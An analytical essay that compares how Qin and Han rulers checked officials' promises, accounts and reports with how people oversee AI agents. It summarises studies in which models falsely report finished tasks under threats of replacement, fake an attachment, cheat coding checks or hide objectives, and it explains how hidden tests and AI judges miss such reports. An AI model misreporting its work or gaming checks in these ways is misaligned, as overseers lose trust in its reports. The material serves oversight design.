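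The incentive to make the best claim is fairly weak. On average, a claim of 93 earns only about 2.6 more than a claim of 85, on a scale where each promised unit is worth 2. A manager who dislikes risk will claim less than the formula predicts, as Weitzman points out, and the planners may not know how much he dislikes it. Being able to make up a shortfall with extra work raises his claim. If that work costs him 3 per unit, he will make up any shortfall rather than lose 4 per unit. The 3 then replaces *g* in the formula, so he claims 100.

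Weitzman's advice on setting the coefficients also suggests an answer to the argument that a surplus deserves punishment because it upsets the ruler's plans. He would make *b* proportional to the value of a unit the planners expected, *a* to the value of an unexpected unit, and *g* to the cost of being a unit short. Unexpected grain is worth less than promised grain but is usually worth something, so *a* should usually be positive. Punishing a surplus amounts to making *a* negative, and the official will then hide the extra grain in his barn.

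The scheme can cover costs as well as output. Weitzman suggests it for government contracts in which the builder knows the likely cost far better than the government does. It would also apply to Han Fei's minister who asks for a small sum and spends a large one. An AI developer could try the same formula as a training reward, treating the agent's estimate of the computing it needs as the claim. The agent would earn more for a lower estimate and a little extra for using less than it estimated, but it would lose heavily for using more.

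### When good results raise the next target

Weitzman's calculation covers a single year, but planners tend to use this year's result to set next year's target, so a factory that does conspicuously well gets a harder one. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Raising next year's target in response to this year's surplus can quickly spoil the scheme. Under the pay formula, every unit added to next year's *t* costs the factory 2. If the planners raise the target by half a unit for each surplus unit delivered this year, that surplus unit earns 1 now and costs 1 next year, so the manager gains nothing by delivering it. If they raise the target by more than that, he gains by holding output back.

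Weitzman knew about the ratchet effect but left it out of his formal model. He expected the scheme to soften the effect because planners were supposed to fix the targets and coefficients for five years at a time. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, a comment on Weitzman's article, Snowberger (1977) began the analysis of how a firm responds when planners adjust its targets. According to lecture slides from the Athens University of Economics and Business, the ratchet effect kept the scheme from working in practice. The slides are weak evidence for a claim about a whole economy, but Weitzman's caveats would lead one to expect this failure.

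The obvious remedy is for the overseer to promise not to raise targets after good results. This promise is hard to keep because last year's harvest is also the best available evidence of what the district can grow. The overseer of an AI agent has an advantage over the king if training scores each job separately and the agent carries no memory between jobs, because the agent then has no future target to keep low. The advantage disappears if a single score covers a long series of jobs in which early success brings harder work later.

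### Why AI agents promise too much, and how they could learn to promise too little

So far AI agents have mostly been overconfident, the opposite fault from Han Fei's cautious official. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished repairs, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the true rate was 35%. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61%, against a true rate of 27%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was right, reduced the overconfidence. For GPT, however, it lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by almost the same amount, so an overseer could have done about as well by lowering every estimate equally.

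*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) reports a similar pattern for eight models acting in physical environments. The models generally predicted near-complete success before starting and lowered their forecasts as they worked.

AI models could under-claim too. They have had no reason to promise less because training has usually rewarded them for success and not for accurate promises. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when a safe answer also earns a reward. In one of their tasks, a model looks at a piece of code and can either call it correct, which earns a reward *b* without any check, or call it buggy and supply an input that makes it fail, which earns *r* if a checker confirms the failure. In another, the safe answer to a maths problem is "I don't know."

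If the model's risky answers succeed with probability *p*, their average reward is *pr*, so a simple prediction is that the model will keep attempting them when *pr* is larger than *b*. With *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 1, for example, the model should prefer a safe answer worth 0.8. As predicted, no run with *pr* above *b* ended with the model abandoning the risky answer. When *pr* was below *b*, models generally did abandon it, unless training improved their success rate quickly enough to make the attempts worthwhile again.

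An official who under-claims is more like a model that says "I don't know" than one that calls buggy code correct, because that model's claim is false, while a claim of 85 is only low. But the official and the model face much the same choice between a small, certain reward and a larger one they might miss.

Bottman and Oblomkov also found a partial remedy in rewarding risky answers generously at first and cutting the reward once the model has become good at them. On a set of logic problems, models trained this way still gave the honest answer at least 67% of the time at the reduced reward. Models trained at that reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. Setting the reward too high causes the opposite error. When the risky answer earned three times as much reward on average as the safe one, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

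### Scoring a stated probability

In many jobs, an agent has no quantity to promise. The postage repair, for example, either works or doesn't, so the useful claim is the probability that it will work. A proper scoring rule scores such claims so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *s* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. Suppose the agent's real chance of success is 60%. If it says 60%, its expected score is

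0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24.

The agent's expected score is 0.33 whether it claims 90% or 30%, so the scoring penalizes exaggeration and false modesty equally here.

Squaring the difference removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the overseer scored the absolute difference between *s* and *o* instead, an agent with a 60% chance of success would expect a score of 0.48 for claiming 60% and 0.40 for claiming 100%. Lower scores are better, so the agent should claim 100%.

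The Brier score has an awkward property when the forecaster is also the one doing the work. An agent that fails on purpose and says it has no chance of success gets a perfect score, much as an official who promises nothing and delivers nothing has matched his claim exactly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, deal with this by rewarding success as well:

reward = *o* − (*s* − *o*)².

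If an agent's real chance of success is *p* and it states a chance of *s*, its expected reward is *p*² − (*s* − *p*)². The penalty (*s* − *p*)² is zero when the agent states *p* honestly, and *p*² grows with *p*, so the agent should also do the job as well as it can. At a 60% chance of success, honest effort earns 0.36 on average, while deliberate failure earns nothing.

The two parts need careful balancing. If the Brier part counts double, honest effort earns *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the agent does better to fail on purpose at anything it would probably get wrong. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with this doubled penalty and saw roughly this behaviour. On a set of reading questions, its accuracy was 9.6% on the hard ones and 53.0%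 on the easy ones, against 21.0% and 62.7% for a model trained on correctness alone. On a set of difficult maths problems, it stopped getting anything right. With the single penalty, accuracy on the reading questions barely changed.

### Training models to judge their own chances

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a model with seven billion parameters, small by current standards. They trained it on 20,000 questions, each with a set of paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from many of these sets, so the model had to detect when it lacked evidence. They measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success.

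| Training reward | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy and made the model's confidence far more informative. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to reason about its uncertainty reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward, not the prompt. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Later work builds on the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

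All of this concerns single answers, but an agent's job may take dozens of steps. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent state at every step how likely it was to finish the whole task, and scored each statement against the final outcome. In a simulated household, the agent's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its task success did not drop. The agent learned to recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling whether a particular attempt was going wrong. Its confidence is therefore more useful for deciding whether to give it a job than when to take the job away, though Hathidara trained each version only once.

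### What heavy penalties do to honest reports

A scoring rule works only if the overseer eventually learns the outcome. Often the overseer learns it from the agent, so the penalty for failure affects what the agent reports as well as how the agent does the work.

Suppose an official has missed his promise. If he admits it, the ruler fines him 10. If he lies, there is a 30% chance that the ruler finds out and fines him 50, an expected fine of 15, so he admits it. If the ruler then raises the fine for an admitted miss to 40 because he wants better harvests, the expected fine for lying is still 15, so the official lies. To make honesty worthwhile again, the ruler would have to raise the fine for lying above 133. A ruler who already executes officials for missing their promises can't make a similar correction, because he has no harsher penalty left for lying.

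Ordinary training on results creates the same problem even without harsh punishment. An agent that fails and admits it gets zero. If it reports success instead, it gets zero when the checker catches the lie and full marks when the checker misses it, so lying can only help.

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models pairs of tasks that differed only in an added inducement, such as a warning that a missed deadline could mean replacement. In tasks that involved reporting what a tool had done, such threats increased false reporting in every model. Among the inducements, however, promised gains produced the highest rates in eight of the nine models, and threats the lowest in seven. Heavy penalties are therefore a danger, but replacing them all with large bonuses for success might lead to more false reports.

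*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on simulated everyday errands. The share of misleading reports ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was adding and removing songs when it received a notice threatening its eligibility for future work. It abandoned the removals, marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions. These rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the test, since Claude Opus 5 gave misleading reports in 36% of Xu and colleagues' tool-reporting tasks that included an inducement. A threat in a prompt also differs from a penalty in training.

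*hacktrace* (2026) penalized a coding model for cheating during training, in one version on the basis of the model's self-reports. In some long runs with a heavy penalty, the model solved fewer problems honestly because it stopped submitting solutions. The penalty probably sometimes fell on honest code and outweighed the reward for passing, which made submitting nothing the safest choice, as silence was for Han Fei's ministers. The decline did not appear with a detector refitted on more complete data.

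### Paying for the report separately

A task in *AgentDecept* shows why rewarding agents only for success is a poor way to get honest reports. The user wanted an agent to forward a return label for a cabinet, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem, while another created a text file, gave it the label's filename, sent it and reported that the printable label was on its way. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

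The alternative is to reward the report for being accurate, whatever it says about the work. OpenAI's "confessions" training (Joglekar et al., 2025) does this. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model gives its main answer and then a separate confession, and the reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the main answer did. The trained models seldom left out something they should have confessed.

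Suppose the postage agent gets 1 point for passing the tests and 1 point for an accurate report. If it fails and says so, it gets 1 point instead of zero. If it uses the ten-line trick and admits it, it gets 2, the same as for an honest repair. The separate reward therefore exposes the trick but doesn't discourage it.

If the shop's owner takes back the first point whenever the agent confesses to a trick, confessing leaves the agent with 1 point. Hiding the trick earns 2 if nobody notices and, say, 0 if somebody does, so the agent does better on average to hide its tricks unless the owner catches at least half of them. It is safer to use the confession as a check on the finished work. The owner can then reject the repair and write better tests without lowering the agent's training reward.

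Some researchers have trained models to admit mistakes in settings where nothing else is at stake. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a set of 385 school-level questions, each used once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The model learns to reply honestly when the user then asks whether the answer was true. The published version (Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this honesty carried over to a much more serious matter, the disclosure of hidden objectives. When questioned, trained models with hidden objectives revealed them almost perfectly, with a detection score of 0.98 out of 1, while untrained ones lied and scored 0. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating the report from the work, by training an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The training examples are models in which the researchers have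 planted known behaviours.

In all these cases the trainers could tell an honest report from a false one because they had written the wrong answers or planted the behaviour themselves. A king who wants to reward his magistrate for honestly reporting a bad harvest still has to find out how bad the harvest was.

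## Measuring results and choosing who measures them

Qin and Han officials counted people, fields, grain, animals and tools, and once a year they sent the totals to their superiors. A ruler who never left his palace could then compare one county with another. But the totals were only as reliable as the people who counted, and they often worked for the official being judged. Anyone who judges an AI agent by its results also has to decide what to measure and whom to trust to measure it.

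### From the granary to the capital

A Qin county contained districts and villages and belonged to a commandery, a unit roughly the size of a small province, whose governor answered to the capital. According to *The Basic Unit of an Empire*, a study of households in early imperial China, only the districts handled the original household registers, and everyone above them worked from copies and totals.

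In the wooden records from Liye, a typical entry for grain leaving the store names the granary head, his scribe, the worker who handed the grain over, and a clerk from the county office who watched the measuring. Clerks recorded many transactions on split tallies like the one in Han Fei's image, with notches cut in the edge to show the amount. A dishonest storekeeper could scrape off the ink and write a new figure, but the notches on the other half would still show the old one.

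Qin's official year began in the tenth month, so counties closed their accounts at the end of the ninth and sent them to the commandery, which sent its own accounts to the capital. Adding up the figures at each level lost information. If one granary in a county is 300 measures short and another is 300 over, the county's total is still correct, and a governor who sees only the total won't notice either discrepancy.

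*State Control of Bureaucrats under the Qin* (Yates, 1995) mentions that Wang Ji, governor of Hedong in the 250s BCE, failed to submit any reports for three years. The missing reports were easy to notice, but the king could not learn from their absence what was happening in Hedong. Yates adds that Emperor Wu of Han is said to have examined the reports he received himself fairly often.

### What a miscount cost

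The tomb at Shuihudi contained a Qin law on checking stores and accounts, usually called the Statute on Verification. Hubei Provincial Museum's *XiaoLü (Statute on Checking), Shuihudi Qin Manuscripts* (2026) describes it as sixty bamboo slips of detailed rules for county and central offices. Yates, citing A. F. P. Hulsewé's translation, gives two scales of penalties. The amounts are in cash, which were bronze coins, and Qin set its fines in military equipment.

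| Fault | No penalty | Reprimand | One shield | One suit of armour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error found when checking accounts | – | under 220 | 220 to 2,200 | over 2,200 |
| Stores left out of the accounts or wrongly issued | up to 22 | – | 22 to 660 | over 660, plus the cost of the stores |

Yates thinks the stricter scale may have applied to the officials in charge of the stores. On either scale, an inspector needed only a count and a price to set the fine. He did not have to prove theft, which helped when only the suspect knew what had happened. But the steps were crude. Errors of 2,300 cash and 23,000 cash both brought a fine of one suit of armour, so an official who had already passed the last threshold faced no further fine for a bigger mistake.

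The rules on stock counts covered surpluses as well as shortfalls, because a surplus also means that the register is wrong. Someone may have collected too much from the farmers, given labourers short rations, or built up a reserve to cover a later loss. An official who concealed a surplus of grain, or used it to fill a gap elsewhere, faced the penalty for theft. Qin law would therefore have treated the official with a secret barn as a thief, although he could be punished only if somebody found the barn.

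Punishing every surplus as dishonest would go too far, as Han Fei argues in chapter 37 of his book. The magistrate of Kuxing reported an unusually large income. His superior, Li Ke, dismissed him, reasoning that a place without profits from forests or marshes could not have earned so much. Han Fei replies that well-timed planting, careful breeding, trade and thrift can all raise income. The surprising figure gave Li Ke a good reason to send someone to Kuxing to investigate, but he treated it as proof of an offence.

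The statute's best idea was to require the head of the office to check the stock with both the outgoing and the incoming storekeeper whenever one replaced the other. If they skipped the check and a shortfall was found within a year, the departed storekeeper and the staff who had stayed were liable, and the newcomer was not. After a full year, the newcomer was liable in his predecessor's place. He therefore had a strong reason to look for shortfalls during his first year.

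### Ranking officials by their oxen

Qin also ranked officials against one another. Inspectors examined plough oxen four times a year and held a general ranking in the first month. The field overseer whose animals came first received a jug of wine and a bundle of dried meat, while the overseer who came last received a reprimand. A man who handled the animals was punished more harshly, receiving ten strokes for every inch of girth his ox lost through ploughing.

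Ranking partly makes up for the ruler's ignorance of what a district can produce, which defeated him when he relied on promises. If a drought takes a tenth off the weight of every ox in the commandery, every overseer fails a fixed standard, but their ranking stays the same because the drought hit them all equally. Someone overseeing AI agents can likewise give several agents the same job and compare their results, to avoid mistaking a hard job for a bad agent. But a ranking also rewards the least bad of a bad group, and it punishes an official year after year for having poor pasture.

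Measuring an ox's girth also covered only a small part of farming. *秦公田生产的经营管理成效* (Liu Peng, 2026), a study of how well Qin managed its public fields, concludes that ox-ploughing was still limited and that most workers there used hand tools. Convict labourers did most of the work, generally without enthusiasm. Liu finds so many problems among the officials in charge that he warns against overrating what the fields achieved.

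*Categorizing Laborers* (Ma 2021) reports that officials at Qianling, the county whose archive survives at Liye, failed to assign their labourers to farming when they should have. A county like that could still have come first in the ranking if it had a few oxen that were fat because they did no work.

### Promotion by years of service

Promotion depended on a different count. Sun (2026), in *"Ordinances on Merit" and the Selection and Appointment of Officials*, examines Han promotion rules that archaeologists found in a tomb at Zhangjiashan, also in Hubei. The abstract dates the rules to 196–186 BCE, but the main text dates their compilation to between the second and seventh years of Emperor Wen, or about 178 to 173 BCE. The later date is more convincing because the legal code from the same tomb has no statute on seizing criminals' families and property, which fits a date after Emperor Wen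 abolished such seizures.

Under these rules, an official earned one unit of service for each full year in his post, and four units made one merit. In the army, two years made one merit. Personally beheading two enemies also earned one merit, as did capturing two prisoners. Each official calculated his own total from his confirmed days in office. His governor, or another official of the same grade, checked the document and sent it to the capital by the first day of the tenth month.

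When a post fell vacant, the candidate with the most merit in the grade below was supposed to fill it. Salary grades were named after bushels of grain, and an official might rise from 200 to 300 and then towards a governor's 2,000. Normally he could count only his service at his present grade, so each promotion reset his total to zero.

Sun traces the system to Qin, and a damaged tablet from Liye records a clerk's calculation for one official, who had spent six years as an assistant and almost ten more in four other posts. The clerk totalled this service at fifteen years, nine months and twenty-five days, then converted it into three merits with three years, nine months and twenty-five days left over. The arithmetic is correct if each month has thirty days.

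Time served doesn't measure how well an official did his job, since a lazy assistant accumulates years as fast as a diligent one. The government still had reasons to like the measure. A superior could check it against the record of appointments, and an official who wanted promotion gained nothing by exaggerating the harvest. *Accounting for Status* (Zheng, 2024) compares status in this period to a currency, in which people could exchange one kind of merit for another and set merits against debts. Years of service suited this kind of exchange because they were hard to falsify.

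The Han government judged officials on more than length of service. A clerk who wanted promotion to one of the better county posts had to be under forty-eight, have run a bureau for two years, and have completed the annual accounts at least once. Xu Tan, who commanded a watch post on the north-western frontier in the first century BCE, received extra credit for autumn archery tests and none for days when he was ill. Another ordinance asked governors to report officials who were "incorrupt and impartial", so that the emperor could promote them out of turn. The emperor had to rely on the governors' judgment because honesty could not be counted.

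Sun calls the arrangement merit-based. It was more so than inherited office, but much of the merit consisted of not being dismissed. People may come to trust an AI agent in a similar way, because it has run for months without trouble, but that record is evidence of reliability only if someone would have noticed the trouble.

### A hearing once a year

Chapter 24 of the *Book of Lord Shang* expresses little faith in annual accounts. In J. J. L. Duyvendak's translation, titled *Interdicts and Encouragements* on the Chinese Text Project, officials make decisions a thousand *li* (several hundred kilometres) away and report on the whole year at once, with a separate entry for each matter. The ruler hears the report only once. He may doubt some entries, but he can't resolve his doubts because the fields and granaries are not in front of him.

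The writer argues against appointing people to watch the officials. Rulers appoint assistants and controllers to stop officials from enriching themselves, he says, but these appointees want to be rich too. Government servants "belong to one body", with the same business and the same things to fear, so they will cover for one another. He gives the example of two men who look after horses and cannot control each other, since both gain from the same abuses. If the horses could speak, the men could not hide anything, because the horses' interests are different.

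His remedy is to connect people's work while keeping their interests apart. Qin's handover rule did this, since the newcomer and the departing storekeeper dealt with the same grain and each wanted the other blamed for any that was missing. The remedy also has an ugly side. The writer wants husbands, wives and friends to be unable to hide each other's crimes, and he says that a ruler with a good system has no use for virtuous people. He also doesn't mention the danger that a watcher who profits from exposing faults may invent some.

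In 106 BCE Emperor Wu tried a more limited kind of watcher. He divided most of the empire into thirteen regions and sent an inspector to tour each one. The inspectors held the 600-bushel grade, far below the 2,000-bushel governors whose conduct they examined, and could ask about only six matters. One was whether powerful families were seizing land and bullying the weak. The other five concerned the governors themselves:

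- whether they ignored edicts for private gain
- whether they punished people unjustly
- whether they made unfair appointments
- whether their sons abused the family's influence
- whether they took bribes from local magnates

The inspectors were to leave everything else alone. This list survives because Yan Shigu, a seventh-century commentator, copied it from an older handbook. Sun shows that Yan misunderstood the ordinances on merit, so what he says about Han law needs some care, but here he was quoting the handbook.

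The inspectors' low grade probably made them more useful, because a junior man could hope to rise by exposing a governor, while a fellow governor might prefer to keep a friend. The short list kept an inspector from running the commandery, but it also meant he missed whatever was not on it, such as an honest governor letting the dykes decay. In 188 CE the court began to replace some inspectors with regional governors who commanded troops, and several of those became warlords. A comparable design for an AI system that monitors other AI agents would let it read widely and raise an alarm, but not change anything.

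### Hidden tests and checks of the actual state

The shop that overcharged for foreign parcels kept twenty orders back from its agent. If the repair still gets a share *f* of all orders wrong, and the twenty are a random sample, the chance that at least one of them exposes the fault is

1 − (1 − *f*)²⁰.

A fault that affects one order in ten will show up 88% of the time, but one that affects one order in a hundred will show up only 18% of the time. The shop would need about 300 hidden orders to have a 95% chance of catching the rarer fault. A small set of hidden tests is therefore likely to miss rare faults.

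Hidden orders also become less reliable as tests with repeated use. Suppose a bad repair has a 10% chance of passing and the agent may keep trying new ones. After ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 65%. If the shop also tells the agent which order failed, that order is no longer hidden.

Hidden tests seem more necessary for longer tasks. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) summarizes SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues that compares how often coding agents pass tests they can see and tests hidden from them. The gap between the two pass rates grows steeply with the length of the task.

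An overseer can also check the state of the system after the agent has finished. In tau-bench, a benchmark from 2024, an agent talks to a simulated customer, and a program then compares the final database with the right answer. The agent's account of the conversation doesn't matter. This is the closest software equivalent to opening the granary and weighing the grain, and it has a similar weakness. If the customer wanted to cancel order 512, a program that checks only order 512 won't detect that the agent cancelled 513 too. Comparing the whole database before and after would reveal the extra cancellation, but then somebody has to decide which of the other changes were legitimate.

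A human reviewer can notice things that no one thought to test, but may have time to check only a small share of the work. Suppose agents complete 1,000 jobs and a person carefully reviews 50 at random. If a tenth of the jobs are faulty, the reviewer will almost certainly find some, but if only one job contains a disaster, there is a 95% chance that the reviewer never opens it. Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. An engineer whose bonus depends on releasing the product this week wants the agent's work to pass, much as an assistant who shares in the profits he is supposed to prevent has a reason to allow them.

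### When an AI system is the judge

An AI judge can read all 1,000 jobs, so people may be tempted to let it replace the person, or even to let the agent judge itself. Park and Choi tested both arrangements in a small pilot with one agent.

The researchers gave the agent a website and told it to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator stood in for the visitors and calculated how many would sign up, based on features of the finished pages such as their size, the length of the text and the number of steps. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach. The researchers confirmed this at the start of every run by having the agent try to fetch a secret string from the simulator and checking that it failed.

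The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them sign-ups had stayed level or fallen. When the system accepted whatever the agent reported, later harmful changes brought results down to 19% below their peak.

The researchers then put a stronger model in charge of accepting changes. It read the complete files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. They told it to reject changes by default and to watch for decorative additions that might put visitors off. Even so, 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

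The experiment is a little unfair to the judge. The simulated visitors followed a formula, and the judge had to guess the effect of each change without seeing how much weight the formula gave it. A person who knew a lot about websites might have done no better. But an overseer who asks a model whether a new page will attract more customers is asking for the same sort of guess, and the model's answer will usually sound confident.

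On a second task, where the files themselves showed whether the agent had succeeded, the same judge did not wrongly accept any result. This helps explain why other results look contradictory. Park and Choi report that EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark, found AI judges so effective at spotting cheating in code that hidden tests added little. But Advani (2026) found that no combination of five judges and five prompts reliably detected agents that declared success after failing. A judge can see cheating that is written into the code, while a false statement about what happened elsewhere may read exactly like a true one.

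The most practical result may be that the agent needed very little feedback. When the system accepted only changes that really increased sign-ups, the agent averaged 113.0 sign-ups if it saw the numbers and 110.0 if it learned only whether each change had passed. If that holds beyond a pilot, an overseer can keep most details of a check secret with little loss in results, which would help hidden tests last longer.

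### Judges that resemble the agent

AI judges also have biases. Park and Choi cite work by Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that the order in which answers appear can affect AI judgments, and that judges tend to favour longer answers and answers like their own. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models can recognize their own writing, and that the better a model is at this, the more it favours its own writing. A developer who uses one model as both agent and judge may therefore reward the agent for writing in the model's own style.

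This can go wrong without any scheming. Suppose the shop's agent takes "abroad" to mean "outside Europe" and leaves parcels to France overpriced. If a copy of the same model writes the hidden tests, it may interpret the word the same way, and the repair will pass all of them. The complaint in Chapter 24 about officials who belong to one body applies fairly well here, although the models share a misreading rather than an interest in profit.

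The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose two judges each miss a fifth of all bad work. If their errors are independent, both miss the same piece 4% of the time. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, the figure is

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8.

If the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, both judges miss 12% of bad work, three times as much as if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 1, the second judge adds nothing. When the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested forecast their own success, their errors were nearer to a correlation of 1, since the models usually agreed with one another and were usually wrong.

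Using a judge from a different company may help, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so the judge may still make the same mistakes as the agent it judges. Giving the judge different evidence, such as the database or the sales figures, would be safer. Another option, closer to Qin's handover rule, is to pass the repaired code to a second agent that must build on it, and to credit that agent for every fault it proves within its first week. Requiring proof matters because an agent rewarded for accusations alone will make them whether or not they are true.

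### Work with no cheap check

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A program can confirm a proof written in a formal language, however long the proof took to find, and counting sacks of grain is easier than growing it. Other work has no easy check, even when everyone agrees on what success would be.

Small improvements in sign-ups take many visitors to detect. Park and Choi's simulator avoided this problem by using the same imaginary visitors in every round, so luck could not affect the comparison, but real visitors vary. If 5% of them normally sign up and a new page raises that to 5.5%, a shop needs roughly 30,000 visitors to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With 200 visitors a day across both versions, that takes about 300 days. If an agent redesigned the page every hour, the shop could not tell which changes had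 helped.

For other jobs, the result arrives too late. A company that asks an agent which of two factories to build will find out years later how the one it built turned out, and will never find out how the other would have done. Legal advice may go untested unless somebody sues. A security review that finds no holes may mean that there are none or that the reviewer missed them, and a hundred days without a breach would fit either explanation. An expert can judge the quality of a long analysis, but checking the argument properly may take almost as long as writing it.

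Splitting a job into parts can make some of them easy to check. A program can verify that every case in a legal memo exists and every quotation is accurate, so a lawyer can focus on the advice. But the parts that are easy to check may then get most of the attention, as Qin's oxen did.

Officials had jobs like this too. A magistrate's dyke may stand for thirty years before a great flood tests it, and by then he has received his merits and retired. His superior can measure the dyke's length and height in an afternoon, but he would have had to watch the labourers build it to know whether the core is packed clay or loose rubble.

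## Finding false reports and altered records

A superior who cannot watch a dyke being built depends on other people's written reports. An official can mislead him by reporting a false figure, by changing the records behind it, or by making sure he is too tired to compare the two. An AI agent can mislead the people who read its reports in the same ways, sometimes without intending to.

### Eighty thousand refugees

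In 67 BCE Emperor Xuan of Han rewarded Wang Cheng, the chancellor of the small eastern kingdom of Jiaodong, with a noble title and a higher salary grade. According to the *Hanshu* (*History of the Former Han*), more than 80,000 displaced people had registered there under Wang's government. Wang died in office soon after he was rewarded. The emperor later had his chief ministers question the officials who brought the annual accounts to the capital, and one of them said that Wang had inflated his number to win the reward.

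Wang's claim of 80,000 new arrivals was large enough to deserve a check. It equaled about a quarter of Jiaodong's whole population in 2 CE, which the *Hanshu* puts at about 323,000. Refugees do sometimes move in such numbers, but 80,000 real people need fields and grain and eventually pay tax, so an inspector could have looked for them in other records.

The accusation against Wang is hardly better supported than his claim. The *Hanshu* does not name the accuser or mention a recount, and Wang was no longer alive to answer. It still includes him in its chapter on model officials. But it adds that many ordinary officials pursued empty reputations from then on, as one would expect after they saw a man gain a title from a number that nobody checked.

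By 49 BCE the emperor distrusted the accounts in general. In an edict that year, he observed that the empire was at peace and demanded less labour than before, yet many people were poor and banditry continued. He complained that the accounts were empty paperwork that officials wrote to deceive him and escape assessment. By comparing the accounts with conditions that officials could not easily disguise, he could tell that something was wrong, but not which of about a hundred commanderies and kingdoms had officials who were lying. He therefore ordered the imperial secretaries to investigate any accounts they doubted.

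### The very old people of Donghai

One summary of this kind survives, on a wooden tablet that archaeologists found in an official's grave at Yinwan, in Jiangsu province. It covers the commandery of Donghai in about 10 BCE. *Paperwork Before Paper* (Watson, 2019) gives its totals as 1,397,343 registered people, of whom 33,870 were eighty or older and 11,670 were ninety or older. The historian Gao Dalun compared these proportions of old people with those in modern populations and concluded that Donghai's were too high to be real.

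A rough calculation supports him. If the first figure includes the second, 34% of the people over eighty were also over ninety. If a constant share *d* of people past eighty die each year and the population is stable, the share over ninety is

(1 − *d*)¹⁰.

For 34% to be over ninety, the yearly death rate *d* has to be about one in ten, which is roughly the rate in rich countries today. If one in five had died each year, only 11%, or about 3,600 people, would have been over ninety.

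Families had good reasons to overstate their relatives' ages. Under rules from about 186 BCE, a man's labour service ended between the ages of 58 and 66, depending on his rank, and people in their early 90s began to receive a monthly ration of gruel. In a study of Han household registers, Xu Yuan and Jin Wen (2023) explain that the government also freed one son or grandson of anyone over 90 from the poll tax and labour service. A household could therefore keep a young man's labour by reporting his 82-year-old grandmother as 90. The governor may have welcomed the inflated ages, since long-lived subjects made his commandery look well run.

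Earlier Qin law tried to stop people from claiming old age too soon. The offender owed a fine of two suits of armour, the village head and elders who failed to report him owed one suit each, and each household in his neighbourhood group owed a shield. All of them also faced banishment. Under such a rule, neighbours have a strong reason to report a lie at once, but if they let it pass, they then have an equally strong reason to hide it.

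Watson doubts that the Donghai figures are fake in the ordinary sense. Tax surveys elsewhere, such as the Florentine one of 1427, also list too many old people. He suggests that many people in Donghai registered as elderly before they were. In that case, the clerks may have honestly copied and added up what families told them.

It would not have taken many such families to inflate the count. Wang, Zeng and colleagues found in *Age validation of Han Chinese centenarians* (1998) that members of China's Han ethnic majority generally report their ages accurately because they remember their birth dates. They also warn that a few people who exaggerate can badly distort the counts at the highest ages, because there are few genuine cases. If Donghai really had 1,500 people over ninety and 80,000 in their sixties and seventies, and one in eight of the younger group claimed to be over ninety, the count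 would have risen to 11,500.

Two other numbers on the tablet don't fit well. The government gave people from about the age of seventy a ceremonial staff topped with a carved turtledove, but the tablet records only 2,823 holders. Even if all of them were over eighty, eleven in twelve people over eighty had no staff. Holders had wide protection from prosecution, and Watson infers that officials were reluctant to hand the staffs out. Officials may have been more willing to accept a doubtful age on a list than to grant a privilege because of it. The totals for men and women, as Watson gives them, add up to 3,137 fewer than the total population. A copying error would explain the difference, and a careful forger would probably have made the totals agree.

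Individual ages would reveal more, because people who guess or invent an age tend to choose a round number. Demographers measure this tendency with Whipple's index, which compares the share of reported ages ending in 0 or 5 with the expected one-fifth. An index of 100 means no preference for such ages, and 500 means that everyone reported one. Ji Ruibin (1994), in a study of misreported ages in Xinjiang, treats an index above 130 as serious and notes that the national index was no higher than 103 in any of China's first four modern censuses. Nobody can calculate the index for Donghai, because the tablet gives only totals.

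### The king who heard the accounts himself

A ruler who distrusts summaries may decide to go through all the records himself. In chapter 35 of his book, Han Fei tells of a king of Qi who was advised that he would never know which officials were dishonest unless he set aside a few days to hear the year's accounts in person. His chancellor, Tian Ying, heard of this, promptly invited him to begin, and had the clerks prepare all the tallies and the grain accounts, down to the last pint. The king stopped for one meal and missed supper, but there was still more than he could take in.

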